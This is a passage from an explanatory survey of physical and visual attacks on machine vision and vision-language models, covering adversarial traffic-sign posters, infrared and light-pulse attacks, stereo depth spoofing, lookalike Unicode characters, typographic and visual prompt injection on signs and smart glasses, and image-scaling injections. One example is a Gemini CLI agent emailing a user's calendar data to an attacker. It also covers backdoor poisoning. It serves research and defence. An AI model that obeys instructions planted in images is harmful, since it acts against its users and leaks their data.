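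Sitawarin's team also proposed an attack that needs no adversarial perturbation. A lenticular print shows different pictures from different angles. A driver's eyes and a car's camera sit at different heights, so they could see different signs on the same board. The team stuck three such prints to an indoor surface and photographed them with a phone from three heights, 1.9 metres away. The model correctly read whichever sign was visible from each height, so training it on adversarial examples would not help. The team tested only fixed positions, so the attack may not work on a moving car, whose viewing angle changes throughout the approach.

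#### Signs from an image generator

Posters optimised pixel by pixel tend to look noisy and odd, and to fit one model too closely. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method that uses an image generator instead. It is an appearing attack, intended to make a detector report a sign where people see a logo or a piece of street art.

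The generator starts with random noise and turns it into a picture step by step, guided by a written description. The team's description replaces features that people use to recognise the sign, such as the word on a stop sign. The detector YOLO v5 then processes the finished picture. The software follows the gradient back through the detector to the generator's inputs and adjusts them until the detector outputs the desired sign. CLIP, the model that matches pictures to text, supplies a second score that keeps the picture close to its description. During this process, the software also varies the view and pastes the picture into real street scenes.

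Ma's team printed the results as posters 60 centimetres wide and filmed them outdoors from distances of up to 30 metres, at various angles and in three kinds of light. On average, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames. The average hides a large difference between the two signs they imitated:

| Conditions (approximate light level) | False stop sign, share of frames | False 5 km/h limit, share of frames |
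|---|---|---|
| Sunny (18,000 lux) | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy (7,000 lux) | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night (80 lux) | 47.8% | 96.6% |

Ma and colleagues argue that even the night-time stop sign could succeed every time against a whole vehicle system, because production cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once. This is plausible for an appearing attack, but they infer it from earlier work on car memory rather than measuring it in night drives. They also report success against two production cars.

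The method improves on its predecessors most in how well it transfers to other detectors. On a sunny day and from straight ahead, the false stop sign fooled six detectors not used to design it, in between 64% of frames (YOLO v4) and 100% (Faster R-CNN). An older pixel-by-pixel attack transferred much worse in a digital comparison across 1,000 different scenes. It fooled the detector it was built on in 98.6% of cases, but none of the other seven in more than about 20%.

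A likely reason is that the generated pictures keep features of real signs that many detectors rely on. These features also make it hard to say when such a picture counts as an attack. In the team's user study, 68% of participants took pictures made by an earlier generator-based method for ordinary traffic signs, and a detector that does the same has hardly made an error. DiffSign's descriptions are meant to prevent its pictures from being mistaken for real signs. Still, it is less surprising that a detector reports a sign when a poster keeps more of a real sign's shape and colours.

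The generator also needs either training data that includes the target sign or a reference image of it. Without a reference image, the method worked in 82.2% of cases for stop signs but only 14.6% for Chinese speed limit signs, which were missing from the training data. Starting from a picture of the real sign largely solved the problem.

### Light that people cannot see

Attacks that use light are harder to discover than printed posters, which stay in place. The light leaves no trace once it is switched off, and some of it is invisible to people.

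Humans can see light up to a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, at the red end of the spectrum, but the silicon in a camera sensor responds up to about 1,000 nanometres. The sensor's colour filters let through a lot of near-infrared light, which shows up as red or purple because the camera has no separate channel for it. Many everyday cameras have another filter that blocks near-infrared, but carmakers often leave it out because it adds cost and makes the camera work less well in the dark.

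Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues used this gap in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They printed a pattern of small squares on transparent film and put it in front of an infrared flashlight aimed at a sign. The squares cast shadows, so the camera records a reddish sign with patches of normal colour, while a person sees an ordinary sign. Earlier attacks imitated visible shadows, snow or weathering. Shadow attacks can only darken parts of a sign, whereas infrared light also changes the colour the camera records.

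The team's software searched for a pattern without needing the model's gradients. It placed squares at random, moved some of them, and kept the new arrangement only if the model's scores changed in the right direction. In simulated near-darkness, this changed the label of 95% of German signs, after an average of 68 tries per sign. For physical tests, the team added expectation over transformation, with variations in viewpoint, distance, brightness, blur and the aim of the flashlight. They kept the ranges modest because too many complicated variations make it hard to find any pattern that works.

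Daylight is the main obstacle, since the flashlight has to compete with the sun. The team measured this in simulation, with the brightness of the flashlight held fixed:

| Light on the sign (lux) | Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | Sign missed by a YOLOv8 detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.4% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 69.2% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 57.2% | 99.2% |
| 4,000 | 15.1% | 95.4% |
| 5,000 | 1.3% | 84.5% |

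The percentages are shares of test images. Making a model classify a sign as one particular wrong sign becomes nearly impossible in moderately bright conditions, and Ma's team measured about 7,000 lux even on a cloudy day. Hiding a sign is easier because the attacker only has to lower the detector's score below its reporting threshold. However, the detector was not very accurate before any attack, scoring 64.9% on a standard measure that combines missed signs and false alarms.

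Zimmer and colleagues ran their physical tests in a brightly lit basement and an outdoor car park, both at about 1,000 lux, which is bright for a room but dim for outdoors in daytime. Using a stationary camera with no infrared filter, they tried ten patterns for each of five goals, such as making a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit or making a detector miss a sign altogether. Indoors, every pattern worked from the default position. Outdoors, eight to ten of the ten patterns worked for each goal. Nine of the ten patterns for one goal also worked on a second camera model.

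They then drove past the sign, starting 30 metres away. At 30 km/h, the top speed they allowed for safety, the attack succeeded in 84% to 98% of frames, depending on its goal. Attacks meant to hide the sign succeeded in 85.7% of frames. Because production cars keep a detected sign in memory for some time, the 14% of frames in which hiding failed might be enough for a car to detect the sign.

#### A display that appears only to the camera

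Kühr and colleagues wanted an infrared pattern that an attacker could switch on for one passing car and off for the next. They used an arm with infrared lights that spins in front of the sign and draws a disc or part of a disc. This relies on persistence of vision, as do shop-window "holograms", which use visible light. A camera records the infrared pattern as a bright shape, while people see a nearly transparent blur.

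The camera records the full shape only if its exposure lasts at least as long as one rotation:

$$t_{\text{exposure}} \geq \frac{1}{f_{\text{rotation}}}$$

The team didn't test in bright daylight, because cameras then use exposures so short that the arm would have to spin extremely fast.

They placed the device in front of a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign and filmed 30-second clips from 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. Across the study they tested ten classifiers and two detectors. They counted any wrong label as a success, which is a weaker goal than producing a chosen speed limit, as in the flashlight study. The most common wrong answer in the main tests was "No Vehicles", a German sign with an empty white disc and a red border, which looks roughly like a glowing circle.

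One classifier misread the stop sign in practically every frame at all four distances. Most of the others still read it correctly at 5 metres but failed almost completely at 20. Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors, was unaffected in seven of its eight tests. With the lights off and the arm still spinning, nearly all the models read the signs correctly, so the arm wasn't blocking the view.

The team chose where to place the device by simulating many positions on the sign and recording which ones caused the most errors. To test whether placement mattered, they moved the device to a position that the simulation had ranked as ineffective. The full disc's success rate against the most vulnerable classifier dropped from 100% to 1.5% at 5 metres but stayed at 100% at 20 metres. Up close, then, the attack depends on covering the parts of the sign that the model relies on. From far away, glare seems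 to cause many of the errors, and almost any bright light in front of the sign might have a similar effect.

In a driving test in an indoor car park, at no more than 10 km/h, seven classifiers misread the speed limit sign in 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the model and the run. If a model misreads a sign at 20 metres but reads it correctly at 5, the car has very little time to react. Both infrared teams used their own cameras and ran the models on recorded video, so no vehicle acted on the results.

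### Pulses that upset the exposure

The attacks so far put a misleading pattern on or near a sign. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, instead aimed pulses of light at the camera, which damaged the image before any model received it.

A single exposure can't capture a dark road and a bright sky equally well, so many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). In one commercial sensor design, the shortest exposure lasts about 0.8 milliseconds and the longest 50. Merging works properly only if the light stays the same throughout. A brief pulse of light from an attacker is much more likely to fall within the long exposure than the short one, and the software then has to merge conflicting images. The attacker doesn't need to know how the software works or synchronise the pulses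 exactly with the camera.

The team tested seven cameras indoors, in low light, with the light source 2 metres away. They compared the pulses with a steady light of matching brightness and with flashes at random intervals, which helps separate the effect of timing from ordinary glare. The results depended heavily on the camera. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light. The figure for a Wyze home security camera was 33.7%. Four of the other five cameras had no frames that dark in this comparison, and some produced brighter pictures.

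The pulses made the Wyze camera's picture much darker than steady light did, but only slightly darker than no added light. The picture's typical brightness value was 9.0 under the pulses, 68.2 under steady light and 11.2 with no added light. The camera still evidently handled the pulsed scene differently, since it switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with pulses and in none of the twenty with steady light or no added light.

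On a camera that was not using HDR, 27% of frames were still at least 50% darker than under steady light, so some of the disturbance must come from other parts of the camera's processing. Only 1% of that camera's frames had the most extreme darkening, which fits the team's explanation but doesn't prove it.

Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a stationary vehicle outdoors with the light 3 metres away. The part of the picture showing a traffic cone was severely darkened in 23% of frames. OpenPilot's screen normally shows either a planned path or a warning that the path is blocked, but under the pulses it showed neither. The team could not see inside the software, so they don't say which component failed.

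In their simulations, the attack's effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime it stayed below about 8% even at the closest range. A car at ordinary speed covers 10 metres in well under a second, so the attack is more worrying for a fixed security camera than for a moving vehicle, unless the light travels with the vehicle.

### Stripes that move an obstacle

A vision system can recognise an object perfectly well and still be wrong about where it is. Many robots, drones and some vehicles judge distance with a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, a shift of $d$ pixels corresponds to a distance of

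$$Z = \frac{f \cdot B}{d}.$$

Nearby objects appear to shift more than distant ones when the viewpoint changes, as you can see by looking at a raised finger with one eye and then the other.

Matching works well when each part of the scene looks distinctive. On a pattern of repeating stripes, the software may pair a stripe in the left picture with its neighbour in the right. For a camera with $f = 1{,}000$ pixels and $B = 0.1$ metres, the distance in metres is $Z = 100/d$, where $d$ is the shift in pixels. An object 10 metres away produces a shift of 10 pixels. If a mismatch makes the software measure 5 pixels, it places the object 20 metres away, and if it measures 15, it places the object at 6.7 metres. The 5-pixel mistake causes a larger error when it makes the object seem farther away, because distance is inversely proportional to the shift.

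Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can control this error quite finely with simple repeating patterns and no machine learning. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. On one commercial camera, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. They also tested an Intel RealSense camera, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo images with laser measurements.

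Earlier attacks on stereo vision required more effort. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes projecting a separate beam of light into each of the two cameras, so that the software pairs two unrelated bright spots and reports an obstacle that doesn't exist. *DepthVanish* (2025) used patterns optimised against neural networks to make a board appear farther away than it was. The error on those networks was smaller in physical tests than in digital ones, as is usual when an attack moves from an image file to a real object. Plain repeating patterns seem to lose less of their effect, probably because it depends on geometry that survives printing and not on a particular network's weights.

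In a real-world driving test of the new attack by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, half a second of exposure to the pattern was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected the pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of that vehicle appear closer to the software than it was. In simulations, the result held at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

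The stripes of an ordinary fence can cause the same kind of error without an attacker, so Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, regards it as a safety problem. Most perturbations in this field are so specific that they would almost never arise by chance, but regular stripes are common, so a manufacturer can look for this fault by driving past fences.

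## How do lookalike characters and misleading words fool machines that read?

An attacker can use text to mislead a machine in two different ways. In a homograph attack, the text looks normal to people, but the software receives different characters. In a typographic attack or a visual prompt injection, everyone can see the words, and the machine gives them too much weight.

### Letters that look the same

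The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look identical in most fonts. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, lists them separately as U+0061 and U+0430 because they belong to different alphabets. Software compares the numbers, not the shapes, so if one letter is swapped for the other, it treats the result as a different word.

Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, studied how such swaps affect language software. When he entered "paypal" in Google Translate, it correctly returned "PayPal" in Russian. After he replaced a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic one, it returned "папа", which means "father".

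The error starts before the text reaches the neural network. The software splits the text into words or common pieces of words and looks each one up in a dictionary built from the training data. Each entry has its own list of numbers, which the network receives as input. A word containing a letter from another alphabet is usually missing from the dictionary, so the software either breaks it into shorter, unusual pieces or replaces it with a general placeholder for unknown text. If the odd spelling has an entry, it probably appeared too rarely in the training data for the network to learn good numbers for it. In each case the network receives different numbers than it would for the normal word, so its answer can change.

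Boucher looked for the most damaging changes without access to the models' internals. His program started with 32 random sets of changes, combined and altered them, kept the ones that did more damage, and repeated this up to ten times. The perturbation budget was the number of changes allowed, from zero to five. A larger budget makes an altered photograph look worse, but text with five lookalike letters looks as normal as text with one.

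He also tried invisible characters, codes that make text appear in a different order from the one in which it is stored, and extra letters followed by a backspace. On an IBM filter for abusive comments, every method except invisible characters reduced performance by up to 75%. With five changes, he could make a model that compares two sentences give the answer he chose up to 80% of the time. About a third of those attempts would have succeeded without any changes, because the chosen answer was sometimes the right one. The 80% figure is for the most effective of the four methods, so lookalike letters alone may be less effective.

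There is much less evidence of harm in safety-critical systems. Boucher's experiments covered translation, comment filtering, sentence analysis and web search. The real misuse he describes is fraud, such as scam emails that used invisible characters to get past spam filters. He also suggests a serious but hypothetical case, in which a government disguises posts inciting violence so that neither translation software nor filters catch them.

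The homograph attack doesn't work on a camera that reads road signs, because the camera receives only the shapes of the letters, and a printed Cyrillic "а" has the same shape as a Latin one. The attack could affect a vehicle that receives text as character codes, perhaps in messages or map data, but Boucher's experiments don't cover that.

### Reading the text back as a picture

Most web browsers partly defend against this by displaying an address with a Cyrillic "а" in a coded form that looks obviously strange. Other software can delete invisible characters and convert known lookalikes to one standard letter, as long as someone keeps the list of lookalikes complete.

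Boucher and three co-authors recommended a more general remedy in 2022, which is to draw the text as an image and use character-recognition software to read it back. Write $v(t)$ for the picture that a text $t$ produces, $r$ for the software that reads it and $f$ for the language model. If two texts $t_1$ and $t_2$ look exactly the same, then $v(t_1) = v(t_2)$, and therefore

$$f(r(v(t_1))) = f(r(v(t_2))).$$

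If a vision model reads the text as a picture, swapping in a perfect lookalike can no longer change the answer. But this guarantee covers only texts that produce identical pictures, and attackers can fool the added vision model in the usual ways.

Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) did this with accents in *When Vision Fails*. Unicode has characters that add a mark to the letter before them, whether or not any language uses the combination. The marks appear as small specks around the letters when the computer draws the text, and a search like the earlier one found the specks that caused the most errors. The team ran the attacks on their own copies of published models. With the read-back step in place, IBM's filter classified 87.6% of comments correctly before the attack and 31.8% after the team added up to five marks to each. Two marks were enough to push its accuracy below chance. A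 translation model that works directly from pictures of text also fell from 57.9 to 24.5 on a standard quality measure.

People did much better. The team asked 194 people to judge whether twelve marked comments were abusive. At least 93% judged each of eleven comments correctly, and 80% were right about the twelfth. The researchers had picked short sentences by hand, so longer or harder texts might have led to more mistakes.

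Deleting these marks before drawing the text stops the attack completely, as Boucher and colleagues point out, but it damages text in languages where the marks carry meaning. Their filter also doesn't remove Unicode's ready-made accented letters, such as "é", so an attacker could try those instead. Where the marks have to stay, the team recommends adversarial training.

### When a label outweighs the object

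In a typographic attack, someone puts a readable word on or near an object, and the model may then name the object after the word. The attack doesn't depend on character codes. CLIP is the best-known vulnerable model, and its weakness probably comes from how it learns.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images and captions from the web. Training pulled the numbers for each image towards those for its own caption and away from those for other captions. To classify an image $x$, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class $c$, such as "a photo of a cup", and chooses the class with the highest similarity:

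$$s(x,c) = \frac{v(x)\cdot t(c)}{\lVert v(x)\rVert\,\lVert t(c)\rVert}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the list for the image and $t(c)$ is the list for the description. Nothing in this training requires CLIP to distinguish a cup from the written word "cup". Words in pictures on the web often match the caption, as on product packaging or book covers, so learning to read them was probably an easy way to find the right match. In the terms of Ilyas's team, a written word is a useful feature but not a robust one, because anyone with a pen can change it.

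In 2021 Goh and colleagues showed that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP identify the object as the thing named on the label. They described this as "reading first, looking later". *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) reports that later work traced the effect to a small group of components in CLIP's last layers, which pass information about text into the final summary of the image.

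The problem extends well beyond CLIP. SCAM, a test that Westerhoff and colleagues published in 2025, uses photographs of objects with handwritten notes. Across 99 models, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, with drops ranging from under 3 points to 66.

#### A robot that picks up the sticker

Iranmanesh and Liu tested whether a sticker with a word on it could make a household robot pick up the wrong object. In a simulator, the robot had to find an object, carry it somewhere else and put it down. Stickers couldn't fool the original robot this way because its detector doesn't compare images with text. They therefore added CLIP, which does, and which overrode the detector whenever an object's similarity to the target word reached 0.28. Without stickers, the right objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and the others between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the target's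 name scored about as high as the target itself, so no threshold could accept one and reject the other.

Each scene contained one sticker, which the robot would probably pass before it saw the real object. The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 runs (67.8%), where each run was a whole task rather than a single image. In the other 19 runs, the robot never got a clear enough view of the word and behaved as it had without the sticker. In 37 of the 40 successes, it picked up the sticker itself. In the remaining three, it picked up a knife that was in front of the sticker.

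Only 59 of the 1,199 runs were usable. In all the others, the robot couldn't find, pick up or carry the object even without an attack. The study therefore shows what a sticker can do to a modified robot on the few tasks it could already handle, but provides little evidence about robots in real homes.

One misreading was enough to mislead the robot because it saved the supposed target's position in a map, much as production cars keep a detected sign in memory. In several runs, it explored for a few more seconds and then returned for the sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu propose three safeguards, none of which they tested: confirming an object from several angles before saving it, treating views that contain printed text as suspect, and checking again just before grasping. The last check may not help much if it uses CLIP, since the sticker was still in view when the robot grasped it.

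### Signs that give orders

A label can change how a system identifies an object. If a vision-language model also decides what a vehicle or robot does next, written instructions can change that decision directly, an attack called visual prompt injection. The instructions may be in plain view or hidden in the image so that people don't see them. An ordinary traffic sign detector isn't vulnerable to this attack, because it can only output boxes with labels from a fixed list and can't follow written instructions.

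In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked three research systems that use a vision-language model to make decisions. One chooses the safer of two rooftops for a drone's emergency landing. Another, DriveLM, prompts the model with a series of questions about images from six cameras on a car, ending with an action such as braking. The third, CloudTrack, follows an object from a drone and uses the model to check which candidate fits a written description. They ran each system with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download.

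Simply holding up an order often failed. DriveLM ignored two plain signs telling it to go ahead and correctly stopped for pedestrians. One of the two worked after the team slightly changed its colours. The researchers therefore wrote software to search for effective signs. A language model proposed short phrases and received feedback on which ones had worked, and a second program then tried combinations of phrases and colours. The goal was a single sign $\pi$ that would work in as many of $n$ pictures as possible:

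$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f\big(p,\,g(I_i,\pi)\big)=y_i^{*}\right]$$

Here $I_i$ is one of the pictures, $g$ adds the sign to it, $p$ is the text the system sends to the model $f$, and $y_i^{*}$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracketed expression counts as 1 when the attack works and 0 otherwise. As with expectation over transformation, the search favours a sign that works from many views. When the team instead designed a separate sign for each landing picture, success rose from 72.8% to 84.4% on those pictures but fell from 71.4% to 48.4% on new ones.

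The team also printed signs and tested them on a small robotic car with another one blocking its way. The attack succeeded if the model told the car to drive on. The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal, with and without a sign:

| System | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
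| DriveLM | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 92.0% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| Small real vehicle (two set-ups) | 4.3% | 87.8% and 92.5% | 17.4% | 54.3% and 42.1% |

The paper's headline figure for drone tracking is 95.5%, somewhat higher than either average in its results. On DriveLM, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's preferred answer 29.4% of the time without a sign, so the sign added only about 25 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to fool on new pictures because it reads text better.

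These rates are for single answers. The team also ran complete landings in a simulator, where the drone chose the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with the sign and in none without it.

The wording mattered more than the colours. With GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain colours fooled CloudTrack 86.5% of the time, while poorly chosen words in optimised colours never did. A conventional adversarial patch, tested on a different model in the landing task, succeeded only 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% of the time when it covered 64%.

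All of these systems are research agents built on general-purpose models from 2024. The attacker also has the large advantage of knowing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. For CloudTrack, the team took the words on the sign from the description in the prompt. The attacker can also test signs on the same model beforehand. Burbano and colleagues argue that system prompts often leak or appear in product documentation, but a manufacturer could at least make them harder to obtain.

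#### Without knowing the question

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed a weaker attacker, who can't query the system and doesn't know what its user will ask. This attacker still needs to know the name the system goes by, because the models were more likely to follow text that addressed them by name. The team tested ten models in simulated streets and homes. Success rates reached 98% on several models, but were only 16% to 35% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The success criterion was lenient, since the target word only had to appear somewhere in the answer.

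On a small real vehicle, the rate fell sharply with distance, from 93% at one metre to 36% at five for GPT-4o, and from 81% to 5% for a large Llama model. No model's rate was above 31% when the camera viewed the text from 60 degrees to the side, although Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to viewing angle. At 50 km/h, a car covers five metres in about a third of a second. Larger lettering would work from farther away, but people would also notice it sooner.

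Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, studied smart glasses, which some blind and partially sighted people use to find exits or check for stairs. They used such glasses to take more than 200 photographs of scenes containing printed instructions, then gave the photographs to 12 models. The tasks included giving directions, judging whether the way ahead was safe and describing a person fairly. The headline success rate for attacks in real scenes was up to 60%, but results varied widely. Of the 72 combinations of model and task, 24 had no successful attacks and five had a success rate of 100%.

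Alibaba's largest Qwen model failed every time on three tasks, including the safety judgement, while the smallest one tested failed no more than 19% of the time on any task. Gemini 3 Flash withstood every attack on the safety task but followed the text's instruction to describe someone negatively 92% of the time. So a more capable model is not necessarily safer, and a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any of these, so the exact rates may not apply to them.

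### Can a filter separate signs from orders?

Ling's team compared two simple defences, each in a strict and a loose version. The first is an instruction to the model to ignore text in the scene, and the second covers the text before the model receives the image. Covering all text worked best, but it also hides the street names, exit signs and warnings that a navigation system needs. The loose versions covered only listed keywords, or limited the instruction to harmful or irrelevant text. They kept more useful signs but let more attacks through, because an attacker can avoid the listed words.

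Li and colleagues tried to separate instructions from ordinary text. Their filter finds all the text in an image and asks a language model to score how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, from 0 to 1. It blurs anything that scores above 0.7 and leaves the rest unchanged. On the safety task, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 15.3% on the largest Qwen model, and from 61.5% to 23.0% on Claude Sonnet 4, the highest remaining rate in any test. In a few cases the filter barely helped. One Qwen model, for example, described people negatively in 7.6% of attacks both with and without it.

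A second prototype compares the model's internal numbers for the original image with those for the blurred copy, and where they differ unusually, it moves the original's numbers towards the copy's. On the navigation task, this reduced the attack's success rate from 34.6% to 7.6% on one model and from 3.8% to zero on another. The prototype relies on the filter to produce the blurred copy, so an instruction that the filter misses will probably get past both.

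Li and colleagues call these early prototypes and want them tested against more varied attacks. The most important missing test is against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the filter and words the text like an ordinary notice. The scorer is also a language model that reads the attacker's words, so the attacker can target it too.

Two older defences change CLIP. Defense-Prefix adds a learned word to each class description, and Dyslexify switches off the components that pass on information about text. Iranmanesh and Liu report that both reduce errors but don't eliminate them. In a robot that saves its conclusions in a map, an occasional error can ruin a task.

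Defending against misleading text is difficult because vehicles are supposed to obey some of the text they see. A worker directing traffic around a closed lane may hold up a sign that no database contains. Burbano and colleagues point out that a household device can accept orders from a fixed list of people, but a car on a public street can't. They conclude that the system has to check whether an instruction makes sense in its situation, and leave the design of that check to future work. Recognising a danger doesn't guarantee a safe decision. In one test with the small vehicle, GPT-4o's output warned that moving forward could cause a collision, but still directed the vehicle to go ahead because the sign suggested it was safe.

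## How can data hidden in an image change what a model sees?

An ordinary image file stores each brightness value, from 0 to 255, as eight bits. The value 200 is 11001000 in binary. Changing the last bit gives 11001001, or 201, and nobody can see the difference. Steganography can hide a message in these last bits, and a 224-by-224-pixel image has room for about 3,000 English words.

The message by itself has almost no effect on the classifier's output. The classifier multiplies and adds the slightly altered values as it would any others, without decoding the last bits as text. On average, half of those bits already match the message, so filling a 32-by-32 image changes about 1,536 values by one brightness level each, in directions unrelated to the model's weights. In the simple model that adds up weighted pixel values, this typically moves the score by about 0.0015, compared with 0.96 for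 the aimed perturbation of 8 levels.

Hidden data affects a model only if some step in the system turns it into something the model responds to. Shrinking the image can do this. Training can too, if an attacker has tampered with the training data so that the model learns to respond to the hidden content.

### Images that change when software shrinks them

Many vision models accept only one image size, so software shrinks larger images first. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps some pixels and throws away the rest. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) explained the weakness with a 4-by-4 image shrunk to 2 by 2. Suppose the software keeps the top-left pixel of every two-by-two block:

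$$\begin{pmatrix} 20 & 200 & 200 & 200\\ 200 & 200 & 200 & 200\\ 200 & 200 & 20 & 200\\ 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 200\\ 200 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only two of the 16 original pixels are dark, but half of the small picture is dark. The effect is much stronger in a large photograph. A 4,000 by 3,000 photograph has 12 million pixels, and nearest-neighbour scaling to 224 by 224 keeps about 0.4% of them. An attacker who sets those pixels controls the model's entire input without changing the other 99.6%.

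Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the search for such images. Their software looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ to a source image $S$ that makes it shrink to a chosen target picture $T$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \text{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed at any pixel of the small picture. The formula doesn't include the model, so the attacker only has to know what size the image is shrunk to and by what method. For a closed online service, the team could work these out in a few minutes with 150 test images.

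The researchers then hid an image of a sheep in each of 935 pictures of other things and sent them to four commercial image-recognition services. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one as a sheep or goat. Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with over 90% confidence. The figures don't measure whether a person would have noticed the sheep.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out when people are likely to miss the hidden picture. If each side of the image becomes $\beta$ times shorter, and the software blends an area $\sigma$ pixels wide to make each new pixel, then the share of original pixels that count is at most

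$$r \leq \left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

When an image shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, nearest-neighbour scaling ($\sigma = 1$) uses a sixteenth of the pixels. A method that blends four pixels in each direction uses all of them, so the attacker has to change the whole image. The team asked 36 people what they could see in attack images. With two common software libraries, most people missed the hidden picture once the image shrank more than fivefold. The attacker can usually make the image shrink that much by starting with a larger one.

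By this analysis, some of the hidden sheep were probably visible, because Baidu's service appeared to blend four pixels in each direction and shrank the test pictures by a factor of only two to three.

#### Instructions that appear after shrinking

The same method can hide written instructions from the person who uploads an image. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits describes its attack on Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for Google's Gemini model. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture. Shrinking it revealed instructions to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address, and the model did so without the user's confirmation. The team had connected the tool to Zapier, a service that links apps, using default settings that approved every action automatically.

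Similar images worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other products. The company gives no success rates, so these demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report success rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash of 84.5% when their software adjusted each image in response to the model's answers and 32.1% for fixed images.

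Results like these need a check that the content was hidden in the full-size image. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if a model misses the content at 512 by 512 pixels and finds it at 64 by 64. This is stricter than testing the small image alone, but because a model judges the full-size image, the test doesn't show whether a person would miss the content too.

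Driving software often resizes images too. Xiao and colleagues note that a sample self-driving model from the chip maker NVIDIA takes images of 200 by 66 pixels, while the cameras recommended for it produce between 320 by 240 and 1,928 by 1,208. But a resizing attack depends on exact pixel values, which someone outside the car can't set. They also found that cropping, blurring or rotating an image before it shrinks can stop the attack from working, and photographing a printed picture does something like all three.

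#### Safe resizing

The most direct remedy is to make every pixel count. Area scaling replaces each block with its average, so the grid above would shrink to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 155 & 200\\ 200 & 155 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To get a value of 20 in the small picture, the attacker now has to lower the whole block's average to 20, a change people can see. When Quiring and colleagues tested this with adaptive attacks, the attacks still produced the wrong label every time, but the hidden picture was visible in every image.

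Area scaling can leave faint traces that confuse the model, so the team also built a filter that replaces each pixel the scaling would use with the median of its neighbours. The filter restored the original label for at least 99.6% of attack images and changed about 1% of answers on normal ones. According to *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), turning on antialiasing, a smoothing option, stopped the tested attacks but reduced performance by a couple of percent. Where developers can't change the resizing, they can screen for attacks. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), Quiring, Müller and Rieck reliably detected attacks that replace the whole picture, even adaptive ones.

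Trail of Bits nevertheless advises against relying on the scaling method. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the exact image the model receives, and requiring confirmation before any sensitive action. The two positions are compatible because Quiring's participants were looking for a hidden picture, whereas someone uploading a file may barely glance at it. A written instruction also only has to be legible to the model. Safe resizing removes most of the attacker's advantage, but a model that can send email still needs the confirmation step.

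Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers behind the median filter, said in a statement from TU Braunschweig (2020) that nobody had reported a real attack of this kind. Five years later, major products still used vulnerable resizing, although the remedy had been public all along.

### Backdoors planted through training data

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used data poisoning, or tampering with training data, to plant a backdoor trigger in a detector for American road signs. They copied some of the training images, added a small sticker to the sign in each copy, and labelled the stickered stop signs as speed limits. Through ordinary training on the original and altered images, the detector learned to recognise stop signs but to classify those with the sticker as speed limits.

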